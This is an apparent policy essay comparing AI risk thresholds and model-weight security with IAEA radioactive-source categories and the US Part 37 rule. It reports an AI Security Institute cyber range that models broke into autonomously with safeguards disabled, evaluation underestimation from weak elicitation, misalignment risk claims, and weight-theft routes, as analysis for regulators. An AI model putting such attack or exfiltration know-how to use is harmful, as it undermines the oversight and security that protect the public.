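On the central estimate, a developer could use less than a tenth of the threshold compute and still produce a model as capable as those the legislators meant to cover. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 14 months, such a model would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and if it halves every five months, about 2 × 10²³. In every case the model falls outside the presumption. On the central estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of ten about every 27 months, so an official who revised the threshold every two or three years would only just keep up.

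The calculation is rough. Ho's team measured how well models predict text, which is related to dangerous ability but does not measure it, and their data stop in 2023. The result also leaves out gains from methods that developers apply after the main training. If efficiency is now improving twice as fast as the estimate because AI systems do part of the research, the threshold would become ten times too high in little more than a year.

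This number is sometimes confused with a much larger one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure describes the price of running a model, and includes savings from cheaper chips and from smaller models that imitate larger ones. It affects how many people can afford to use a dangerous ability, but using it in the formula above would greatly overstate how quickly the training threshold becomes outdated.

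A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models, because more developers cross it as chips improve and budgets grow. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also tested a moving threshold of the kind Hooker had proposed, which covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

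A moving threshold keeps the number of regulated models steady, which is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff. But it releases a model from scrutiny when somebody else trains a bigger one, even though a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2028. The IAEA's boundaries do not depend on the strength of the world's largest source, and a scale of hazard could hardly work if they did.

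### Capability thresholds at three companies

Capability tests measure more directly what a model can do. Evaluators give the model expert questions, compare how well people perform dangerous tasks with and without its help, or have it carry out a task in a simulation. Companies then compare the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework of such thresholds and safeguards in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

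The table paraphrases the thresholds of three leading developers in the areas where their frameworks overlap most. Anthropic's come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which has a High and a Critical level. Google DeepMind's come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
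|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons of catastrophic potential; separately, replacing the rare experts needed for novel ones | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Critical: helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the work without people | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
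| Cyberattack | No threshold in this policy | High: automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: doing so against many hardened critical systems, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Replacing all its research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation | High: the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: full automation, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Substantially faster progress than in the past, or full automation of any Google team that improves AI |

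Each threshold describes a real-world condition, such as a novice now being able to make a weapon, so someone has to judge whether a model's test score means that the condition has been met. Radioactive sources require almost no such judgment, because once a source's activity is known, the rest is simple division.

The companies give some terms a number or a comparison. Anthropic's policy describes weapons that could be as damaging as COVID-19 or worse, teams with millions of dollars, and specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds. It allows a factor of five when judging whether AI could replace the company's researchers at competitive cost. But no number defines how much help is "significant", so two careful evaluators could reach different answers from the same trial with novices.

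The measured hazard of an AI model also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model might seem harmless because it adds only a little to the one before. The D value does not need a fixed date, because the harm from a capsule does not depend on which other capsules people already own.

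Anthropic has also kept changing its wording, issuing five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. In April it clarified that its AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, and in May it revised the threshold for novel weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable for a young field, but it makes categories hard to compare over time. The IAEA tried to avoid this problem by asking countries to use the same five categories.

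Versions before the February rewrite matched capability thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, which came close to a category scale. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic now asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, because it cannot say in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold or what safeguards will be enough. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

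A test can also underestimate what a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, the techniques evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of low hazard than a low reading on a working radiation meter, because the model might have succeeded with methods its evaluators didn't try.

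### A test of cyberattack ability

The most demanding published test of an AI model's hacking ability came out on December 1, 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network where a model has to break in and reach a goal without human help. Earlier that year the institute used The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. The institute then built harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

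The designers of Zero Energy spent five months on its network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but the designers did not deliberately leave one in Zero Energy, so a model had to find one they had overlooked.

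| Model (OpenAI) | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models tested their own ideas by experiment and wrote or fixed the tools they needed, which no model had done before in the institute's ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

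Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. It is less certain how far the result carries over to other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The AI Security Institute also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect public use.

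Switching off the safeguards was, however, the right choice for setting a hazard category. The D value likewise assumes that protection has failed, because the category should show what the source could do in that case. A test with safeguards on would help customers and insurers, but it measures the model and its protection together, so a regulator could not use it to decide how much protection to demand.

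The result also shows how a test can stop distinguishing between models. The Last Ones stopped doing so once a model completed it, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy the first time the institute tested it. The IAEA's scenarios do not have this problem, because the radiation dose that destroys bone marrow stays the same. Recording the time and cost of each success would partly solve the problem for AI tests. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 36 percent of the time and 39 percent of the money that its predecessor did, so the range still distinguishes between two models that both pass. This measure would remain useful after the first success, though it would shift with the price of computing and the attacker's starting access.

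OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber capability when it launched the model in November, and the institute considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out the Critical level for that model. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in two ways. It can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. Zero Energy gives good evidence for the second ability but much less for the first, because it is a single simulated network. A rating of "cannot rule out" is a cautious way to handle this gap, but it means a model can enter the top category because its evaluators are unsure.

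### Estimating expected harm

Compute and test scores leave open how much damage would follow if people misused a model. An estimate of expected harm tries to answer this by adding up the possible bad outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

Expected harm = Σᵢ pᵢ × hᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i in a given period, and hᵢ is the harm it would do, for example in deaths. Insurers and safety engineers use the same sum. For AI, the probabilities usually come from expert opinion, because there is little or no record of the worst outcomes.

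In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled forecasters, to estimate the annual probability that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 percent if developers also kept such models closed and hard to manipulate and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their orders.

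If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum that counts, these probabilities would imply 300 expected deaths a year without the new abilities and 1,500 with them, a difference of 1,200. But the survey question sets no upper limit on deaths, and if qualifying epidemics killed a million people on average, the difference would be 12,000. A reasonable change in one assumption changes the estimate tenfold, which is the full width of Category 3 on the IAEA's scale. The probabilities are also medians of answers that varied widely.

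The survey also shows that expert forecasts of timing can be badly wrong. Most of the experts did not expect models to match the virologists on the laboratory test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to a follow-up test that the institute included in the study.

Expected harm comes closest to what regulators care about, and it shares one of the D value's most useful properties, because harms from separate dangers can be added together. But adding overstates the harm from similar models. Ten identical radioactive capsules in a storeroom have ten times the ratio of activity to D value that one has. If ten companies release models that give a novice the same help, though, the expected harm is far less than ten times that of one release, because the novice needs only one of them.

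Using a risk estimate to choose a model's category can be circular. In the survey, the safeguards cut the estimated risk by almost three quarters. A regulator who used the lower figure would put the model in a milder category and require fewer safeguards, which would make the figure wrong. To avoid this, an estimate would have to assume that the safeguards had failed, as the D value does. It would also have to use a fixed set of attackers and defenders, or two agencies would rank the same model differently. Estimates of economic damage from dirty bombs have a similar weakness, because they depend on which city is attacked.

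Companies already reason about expected harm, but mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) on eight claims. One is that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and another is that an unknown, severe and pervasive form is "very unlikely". Readers can follow this reasoning, but they cannot use such words to compare two companies or to tell whether a risk has doubled since the last report.

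### Where judgment enters

The IAEA's categories rest partly on judgment, and an AI scale would have to rely on judgment more often. Nobody has yet calculated a figure that outsiders could compare the result with.

*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, sorts AI systems into five tiers, from 0 to 4. The first four depend on a judgment of how many of three qualities a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but narrow and not autonomous, so it belongs in Tier 1. So does OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, which was general but unreliable. The two share a tier although the ways people could misuse them have little in common. Tier 4 covers any system that used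 more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or that runs at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, regardless of the three qualities.

A recent decision at Anthropic shows how much can depend on judgment. The company's AI research threshold is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automation. For the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have without significant AI help, and twice the fastest extended rate seen before such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

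In Anthropic's illustration of the doubling, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year has to bring as much progress as two normal years, which is 9 × 9 = 81. To apply the test, the company needs a figure for the normal year, but nobody can observe a normal year once AI has begun to help with research. Even before that, ruling out the company's older version of the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", as Anthropic wrote in February 2026.

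On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the second route measures the pace of a company's research, which is not a property of any single model. Unlike a radioactive source's category, which always belongs to an object an inspector could find, this category belongs to a laboratory and partly to models that do not exist yet.

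Expectations are worth counting because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof will apply its safeguards late. In a version of the filing dated November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it occurred. Regulators of radioactive sources do not face this delay, because a manufacturer can calculate a capsule's activity before making it.

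The drawback is that outsiders can check very little. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its August risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. At the precision of the IAEA's D values, 1.97 rounds to 2. The measure is too uncertain to distinguish a factor just under two from a factor of two, so the category depends on who makes the decision.

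At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. The board and an independent trust receive the report, and in some cases outside reviewers must comment on it publicly. METR could examine the acceleration already present in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing other material, including forecasts for future models. In the November filing, Anthropic did not state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

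## Security duties that rise with the category

A regulator can use a source's category to decide how well the holder must guard it against theft. The IAEA recommends a scale of protection for this, and the United States has made part of it binding. AI companies also grade the protection of their models' weights, but they mostly base the grades on the attackers they expect.

### The IAEA's three security levels

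The IAEA's current guidance is *Security of Radioactive Material in Use and Storage and of Associated Facilities* (Nuclear Security Series No. 11-G, 2019, revising a 2009 document). It assigns Level A security to Category 1 sources, Level B to Category 2 and Level C to Category 3. For Categories 4 and 5 the IAEA expects only ordinary safety controls, such as keeping an inventory and locking the source away.

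At each level the holder has to detect and delay a thief and make sure that someone responds. The table paraphrases the aims in the 2009 edition, which had the same three levels.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Prevent theft | Minimize the likelihood of theft | Reduce the likelihood of theft |
| Detecting removal | Immediately, even if the thief is an insider | Detect any attempt | Detect that the source has gone |
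| Delay | Long enough after the alarm for responders to stop the thief | Enough to minimize the likelihood of theft | Enough to reduce it |
| Response | Immediate, with enough people to prevent the theft | Immediate start of a response | Appropriate action after a theft |
| Suggested check that the source is present | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |

At Level A, barriers must hold after the alarm sounds for longer than it takes to confirm the alarm and get responders to the site. If a guard needs 2 minutes to confirm an alarm and the police need another 12 to arrive, the remaining barriers must hold for more than 14 minutes. A door that the thief opens before the alarm sounds does not count toward that time.

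The IAEA lets regulators prescribe specific security measures, set a security goal that holders must meet against the attackers described in a national threat assessment, or combine the two. The category therefore sets the starting level, and a government that knows of a group looking for radioactive sources can ask for more security.

### The US rule

The main US security rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013), usually called Part 37. It followed orders that the NRC issued after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), which proposes loosening the rule, estimates that about 960 license holders are subject to it, 260 authorized for Category 1 quantities and 700 for Category 2. State governments supervise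 about 780 of the 960 under agreements with the NRC. Indiana became the 41st state with such an agreement in September 2026, according to Newsroom America.

An employer may let someone near the material unescorted only if the person's job requires it and a designated reviewing official has judged the person trustworthy and reliable. The background investigation covers the previous seven years. The employer sends fingerprints for an FBI criminal records check, confirms the person's identity, education and past jobs, and speaks to references, including, if possible, some the applicant did not suggest. The official may not refuse someone solely because of an arrest that led to dismissed charges or an acquittal. The employer must repeat the fingerprinting and records check every ten years.

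The material must stay inside a security zone, which people can enter only through controlled access points or which approved staff watch at all times. Visitors without approval need an escort who keeps them in sight. Holders must be able to detect any unauthorized entry without delay, using a monitored alarm, monitored video or people on site. They also need backup power for the detection system, or an alarm and a response if the system fails.

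If someone tries to steal or sabotage the material, the holder must ask the local police without delay for an armed response. The holder must also contact the police at least once a year to describe the site and its security. If the police decline to take part, or do not answer within 60 days, the holder must tell the NRC within three business days. The holder can only request a timely response, and Part 37 sets neither an arrival time for the police nor a period for which barriers must hold. A hospital could comply fully and still fail the IAEA's Level A, which compares those two times.

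After a theft or attempted theft, the holder must notify the police immediately and the NRC within four hours of discovering it. A written report is due within 30 days.

Most of these duties are identical for both categories. The clearest differences are in how quickly the holder must notice that material is missing.

| Duty | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect unauthorized entry | Without delay | Without delay |
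| Detect removal of the material | Immediately, by sensors with an alarm, monitored video or direct watch | By a check at least once a week |
| During maintenance or exchange of a source | Enough approved staff to watch the source continuously | No such requirement |
| Background checks, police contact, four-hour report | Required | Required |

The biggest step is into Category 2. A holder of 0.99 TBq of cesium-137 is outside Part 37, while a holder of 1 TBq has to run background checks, install intrusion detection and coordinate with the police. The NRC's general radiation rules require the smaller holder to secure the source against removal but largely leave the method to the holder. The IAEA's Level C would give the smaller holder an intermediate set of duties.

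### Reachable through a single barrier

Part 37 applies to "aggregated" quantities, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as accessible through the breach of a single physical barrier. The holder divides the activity of each substance behind that barrier by its Category 2 threshold and adds the results. The rules apply if the sum is 1 or more. The Category 2 threshold is ten times the D value used in the IAEA's aggregation formula, which makes it 1 TBq for cesium-137 and 0.3 TBq for cobalt-60.

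Suppose a company stores six cesium-137 sources of 0.5 TBq each. In one locked room they add up to 3 TBq, a Category 2 quantity, so all of Part 37 applies. If the company puts each source in a separate room with its own lock, so that no single breach gives access to more than one, each room holds only 0.5 TBq, which is below the Category 2 threshold. Part 37 then does not apply, although the company still has 3 TBq at the same address. By adding five locks, it avoids the fingerprinting, the monitored alarm, the weekly check, the yearly call to the police and the four-hour report.

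Keeping the sources in six separately locked rooms is legal and gives some protection, because a thief who breaks one lock gets only a Category 3 source. But a thief left undisturbed for a weekend could open all six rooms, and without a monitored alarm the theft might go unnoticed until Monday. The IAEA's wording on aggregation is broader and lets a regulator add up the sources in a whole building.

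A holder can also meet the definition unintentionally, for instance by moving gauges from several work sites into one shed. Part 37 requires a holder who is new to these duties to notify the NRC at least 90 days before bringing together a Category 2 quantity, which holders can do only if they keep track of their total.

### The proposal of April 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The Part 37 proposal appeared on April 9, 2026. The savings in the table are the NRC's undiscounted ten-year estimates.

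| Current requirement | Proposed change | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Security refresher training every year | Every three years | $70.9 million |
| Weekly check that Category 2 material is present | Removed | $32.1 million |
| Fingerprinting and records check repeated every ten years | Removed | $5.4 million |
| Testing of alarms and other security equipment, usually yearly | Removed | $1.7 million |
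| Contact with local police every year | Every three years | $1.2 million |
| A way to disable vehicles carrying sources, other than taking the key | Taking the key is enough | $0.5 million |
| Sworn certificate about the reviewing official goes to the NRC | Holder keeps it | About $24,000 |

The total is $111.7 million. Training and the weekly check account for 92 percent of it, and repeat background checks and equipment testing together for about 6 percent. The NRC would also drop the requirement for continuous and backup communication links between security systems, reasoning that holders must be able to detect and respond to a theft anyway.

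The weekly check was meant to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed. The NRC now considers it unnecessary because many Category 2 devices, such as radiography cameras, are used daily, so staff would soon notice if one were missing. It also cites a low likelihood of accidental loss and the continuing duty to detect unauthorized entry.

The first reason has a problem, because the current rule already accepts use of a source as verification that it is there. A radiography firm that takes its cameras out every day therefore complies with almost no extra work. The check is a burden mainly for holders whose sources sit idle, and in those places daily work would not reveal a theft. Idle sources have a bad record, including the Goiânia machine and the irradiator that Delhi University auctioned off. The same point casts doubt on the savings estimate, which assumes that each of the 700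 holders spends an hour of a manager's time on the check every week, at $88.10 an hour.

Entry detection is also a weak substitute against insiders. An alarm for unauthorized entry will not sound when an approved employee walks in during a shift and leaves with a source. The proposal would still require immediate detection of removal for Category 1 material, but for Category 2 it would leave general duties to monitor and respond, with no stated interval for confirming that the source is there.

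On equipment testing, the NRC argues that normal operation exercises the alarms, so a failure would be noticed and repaired. That is true of some faults, such as a door sensor that sends false alarms. But a sensor that has stopped sending any signal looks the same as a working sensor on a door that nobody has forced, and only a test can tell them apart. The NRC estimates that testing takes two hours of work a year, or about $176 per holder, so there is little to gain from dropping it.

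### What the absence of revocations proves

The NRC justifies ending the repeat background checks by stating that, since the requirement took effect in March 2013, no reinvestigation has produced information that led an employer to revoke someone's access. It adds that employers can withdraw access at any time if they learn something troubling, without waiting for the ten-year check.

The figure is relevant evidence. The case for keeping repeat checks would be strong if they had been removing dozens of people with serious convictions, but they evidently have not. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of checks, which the NRC did not give when it explained the change. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. If employers had completed 3,000 reinvestigations,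 zero revocations would be compatible with a true rate of one in 1,000. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what that one person could carry out of the building.

The record is also short, because someone first investigated in 2013 was not due for a repeat until 2023. Many people can therefore have had at most one repeat. People approved under the earlier fingerprinting orders came up for renewal first, and the NRC states that all of them have now had at least one repeat check. These people were probably less likely to have problems for a check to find, since they had held the same sort of trusted job for years.

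A count of revocations would also miss some effects of the checks. An employee with a criminal conviction who expects a records check may resign or move to another job first, and the employer would record that as a departure. Others may behave better because they expect to be checked. Both effects would be hard to measure, so they are weak reasons to keep an expensive rule, but this one costs only about $560 a year per holder, by the NRC's figures.

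It is also unclear how the NRC knows this. Employers make these decisions and keep the records, and states supervise four-fifths of the employers. The NRC wrote that it had no data on a related question, how many certificates for reviewing officials the states receive each year, and had to extrapolate from its own license holders. It may have asked the states about revocations, but the proposal does not describe a survey.

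The argument that employers can act on new information at any time is also incomplete, because a conviction in another state may never reach them. The repeat records check requires the employer to look for one. A service that notified employers whenever an approved person was arrested would work better than a check every ten years, and the FBI already runs one of this kind, called Rap Back, for some licensing agencies. If the NRC had proposed such a replacement, the absence of revocations would have been a reasonable argument for it.

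### Objections and current status

The American College of Radiology (2026), whose members include physicians and physicists who work with these sources, opposed ending the testing requirement. It wrote that security systems need testing and maintenance in cooperation with their vendors, and suggested that the NRC require the manufacturer's schedule or adopt a national standard. It also wanted to keep yearly training, because hospital staff turn over and the training is "not overly burdensome". These objections deserve attention because the changes would save the College's members money, and most of the projected savings come from the change to training.

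The American College of Radiology sided with the NRC on other points. It supported contacting the police every three years and ending weekly checks, or failing that, making them quarterly for devices not in use. It called theft unrealistic for hospital devices because they are large and their sources are sealed inside. That is probably right for a staffed hospital, though the scrap collectors in Goiânia stole the source from a large teletherapy machine in an abandoned building.

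The American Society for Radiation Oncology, ASTRO (2026), supported more flexibility but warned against weakening current safety standards. In *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security*, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors lighter regulation of nuclear technology, supported the goal of reducing the burden and many of the changes.

State regulators, who would have to apply most of the new rule, mainly objected to the process. Patrick Mulligan (2026), in *60-Day Extension to Review Proposed Regulation Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection*, asked the NRC for more time on behalf of an association of state radiation officials. The comment period still closed on May 11, 32 days after publication. In the NRC's *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States* (2026), a transcript from that June, a state official told commissioners that the NRC had been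 bringing states into its recent rulemakings "after things had already been decided". She did not single out Part 37.

At the NRC meeting, Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs the states' organization, described shortages of staff, training and expertise in state programs, and said that moving courses online had hurt inspectors' skills. In places, the proposal replaces paperwork with inspection. For example, the NRC would stop collecting certificates for reviewing officials, and its inspectors would check on site that holders had completed them. Such checks are a weaker safeguard if many states lack experienced inspectors.

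The proposal has not taken effect, so holders must still follow the existing requirements, including the weekly check. In March 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a policy group that tracks the NRC's rulemaking, listed November 26 as the planned date for the final rule. By September its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed March 31, 2027. The NRC (2025) has separately proposed new examples of violations of these security rules for its enforcement policy.

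### RAND's five levels for model weights

The best-known scale for protecting AI models comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in a chip, and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

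| Level | Attacker it should stop | Illustrative resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
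| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND lists the measures it expects each level to require. Developers should keep fewer copies of the weights on fewer systems, give fewer people access to them, and harden the software through which staff use the model. At higher levels, they should keep the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

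RAND's security levels do not measure harm. A developer could protect a harmless chess program to SL4 or a dangerous model to SL1, and both would fit the definitions. Companies use their capability thresholds to decide which models need which level.

### What companies and the EU require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 links security to hazard category most directly. It recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons or cyberattack, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The company reasons that someone who stole an AI research model and had enough computing power could use it to develop the other dangerous abilities. It also states that its security measures will be worth much less if other developers do not adopt similar ones,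 and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

SL2 looks low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Even if the people who need such help are unlikely to be good hackers, a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, giving amateurs the model without their having to break into anything. A stolen radioactive source may also end up with someone other than the thief, but a thief can sell a capsule only once, while weights can be copied and sold many times.

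OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 does not use RAND's levels. A model with a High capability needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, which includes restricted access, monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical capabilities, and the framework called for halting further development until it had. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating for cyber capability. Under the 2025 framework, that rating would require the security standard that had not yet been written.

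Anthropic used to tie security to its AI Safety Levels. Its ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or people a state had recruited or coerced. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it ended the automatic link between thresholds and these levels.

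The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk. An earlier draft of the code named SL3 as the minimum. The final text does not name SL3 but asks for something close to it. Each company is asked to set a security goal that covers non-state external attackers, insiders, and any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The code also contains measures familiar from source regulation, such as background checks for people who can reach unreleased weights and a secure list of every device and location where the weights are stored.

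The code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. The holder of a cesium source, by contrast, must protect it even if someone else has left a stronger source unguarded. The exemption makes sense for model weights, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one that is free. But it means that a company's duty to secure its model can disappear because another company releases a more capable one.

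California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased model weights, but it does not prescribe a level of protection.

### What is known of actual security

Outsiders know little about how well AI developers protect their weights. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account would help a thief. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires holders of radioactive sources to restrict access to their security plans. But NRC and state inspectors can examine a hospital's security, while no US agency has a comparable routine right to inspect an AI company.

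The known leaks of weights came from people the developer had allowed to have them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model made by the French company Mistral. For radioactive sources, background checks and the weekly check address the risk from approved people. A weekly check would not have helped with these leaks, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

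In July 2024 the New York Times reported that an outside hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems the year before and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Thefts of weights may have gone unnoticed, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence of good security, much as an absence of revocations is weak evidence of trustworthy staff.

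Anthropic has described more of its measures than most. When it activated ASL-3 it reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve certain access to weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit works like the IAEA's delay function, because a large model takes time to move. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits:

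At 10 gigabits per second: 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, about 13 minutes

At 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, about 9 days

At the slower speed, the company has nine days to notice the transfer and cut the connection, far longer than any locked door would delay a thief. The limit on transfer speed does not protect against an insider who can remove a disk, or a thief who compresses the file first, losing some quality.

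### Grading by harm and grading by attacker

Part 37 sets duties according to the harm a source could do, and most of the duties are concrete. An inspector can see whether a monitored alarm exists, read the list of approved employees and ask for the date of the last police contact. RAND's levels instead describe an outcome, that a certain kind of attacker will probably fail. A company can install every measure on RAND's list and still fall short because of one misconfigured server. Testing by skilled outside attackers gives some evidence of whether a company meets a level, but the testers may fail only because they had less time than a real thief would.

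A weakness of the concrete approach is that compliance can become an end in itself, and meeting the rule may show little about whether the protection would work, as the missing delay requirement in Part 37 suggests. RAND's approach focuses on the attacker, which suits a field where methods of attack change every few months and a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date.

The protection a model needs also depends on how capable its likely thieves are, which depends on the model's value as well as the harm it could do. Few people want to steal a cesium irradiator, and those who do seldom have a government behind them. Model weights have great commercial and strategic value, so capable states may want to steal a leading model even if it poses no special danger. For radioactive sources, the IAEA sets the security level from the category and adjusts it through the threat assessment. Google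 DeepMind's framework does something similar by attaching an attacker-based security level to each capability threshold.

The two fields differ most plainly in how quickly a theft must be reported. A holder of a Category 2 source has four hours to tell the NRC. Signatories of the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Under California's SB 53 the limit is normally 15 days, and stolen weights count as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Fast reporting matters at least as much for weights, because someone who learns of the theft quickly may still find the copy before the thief passes it on.

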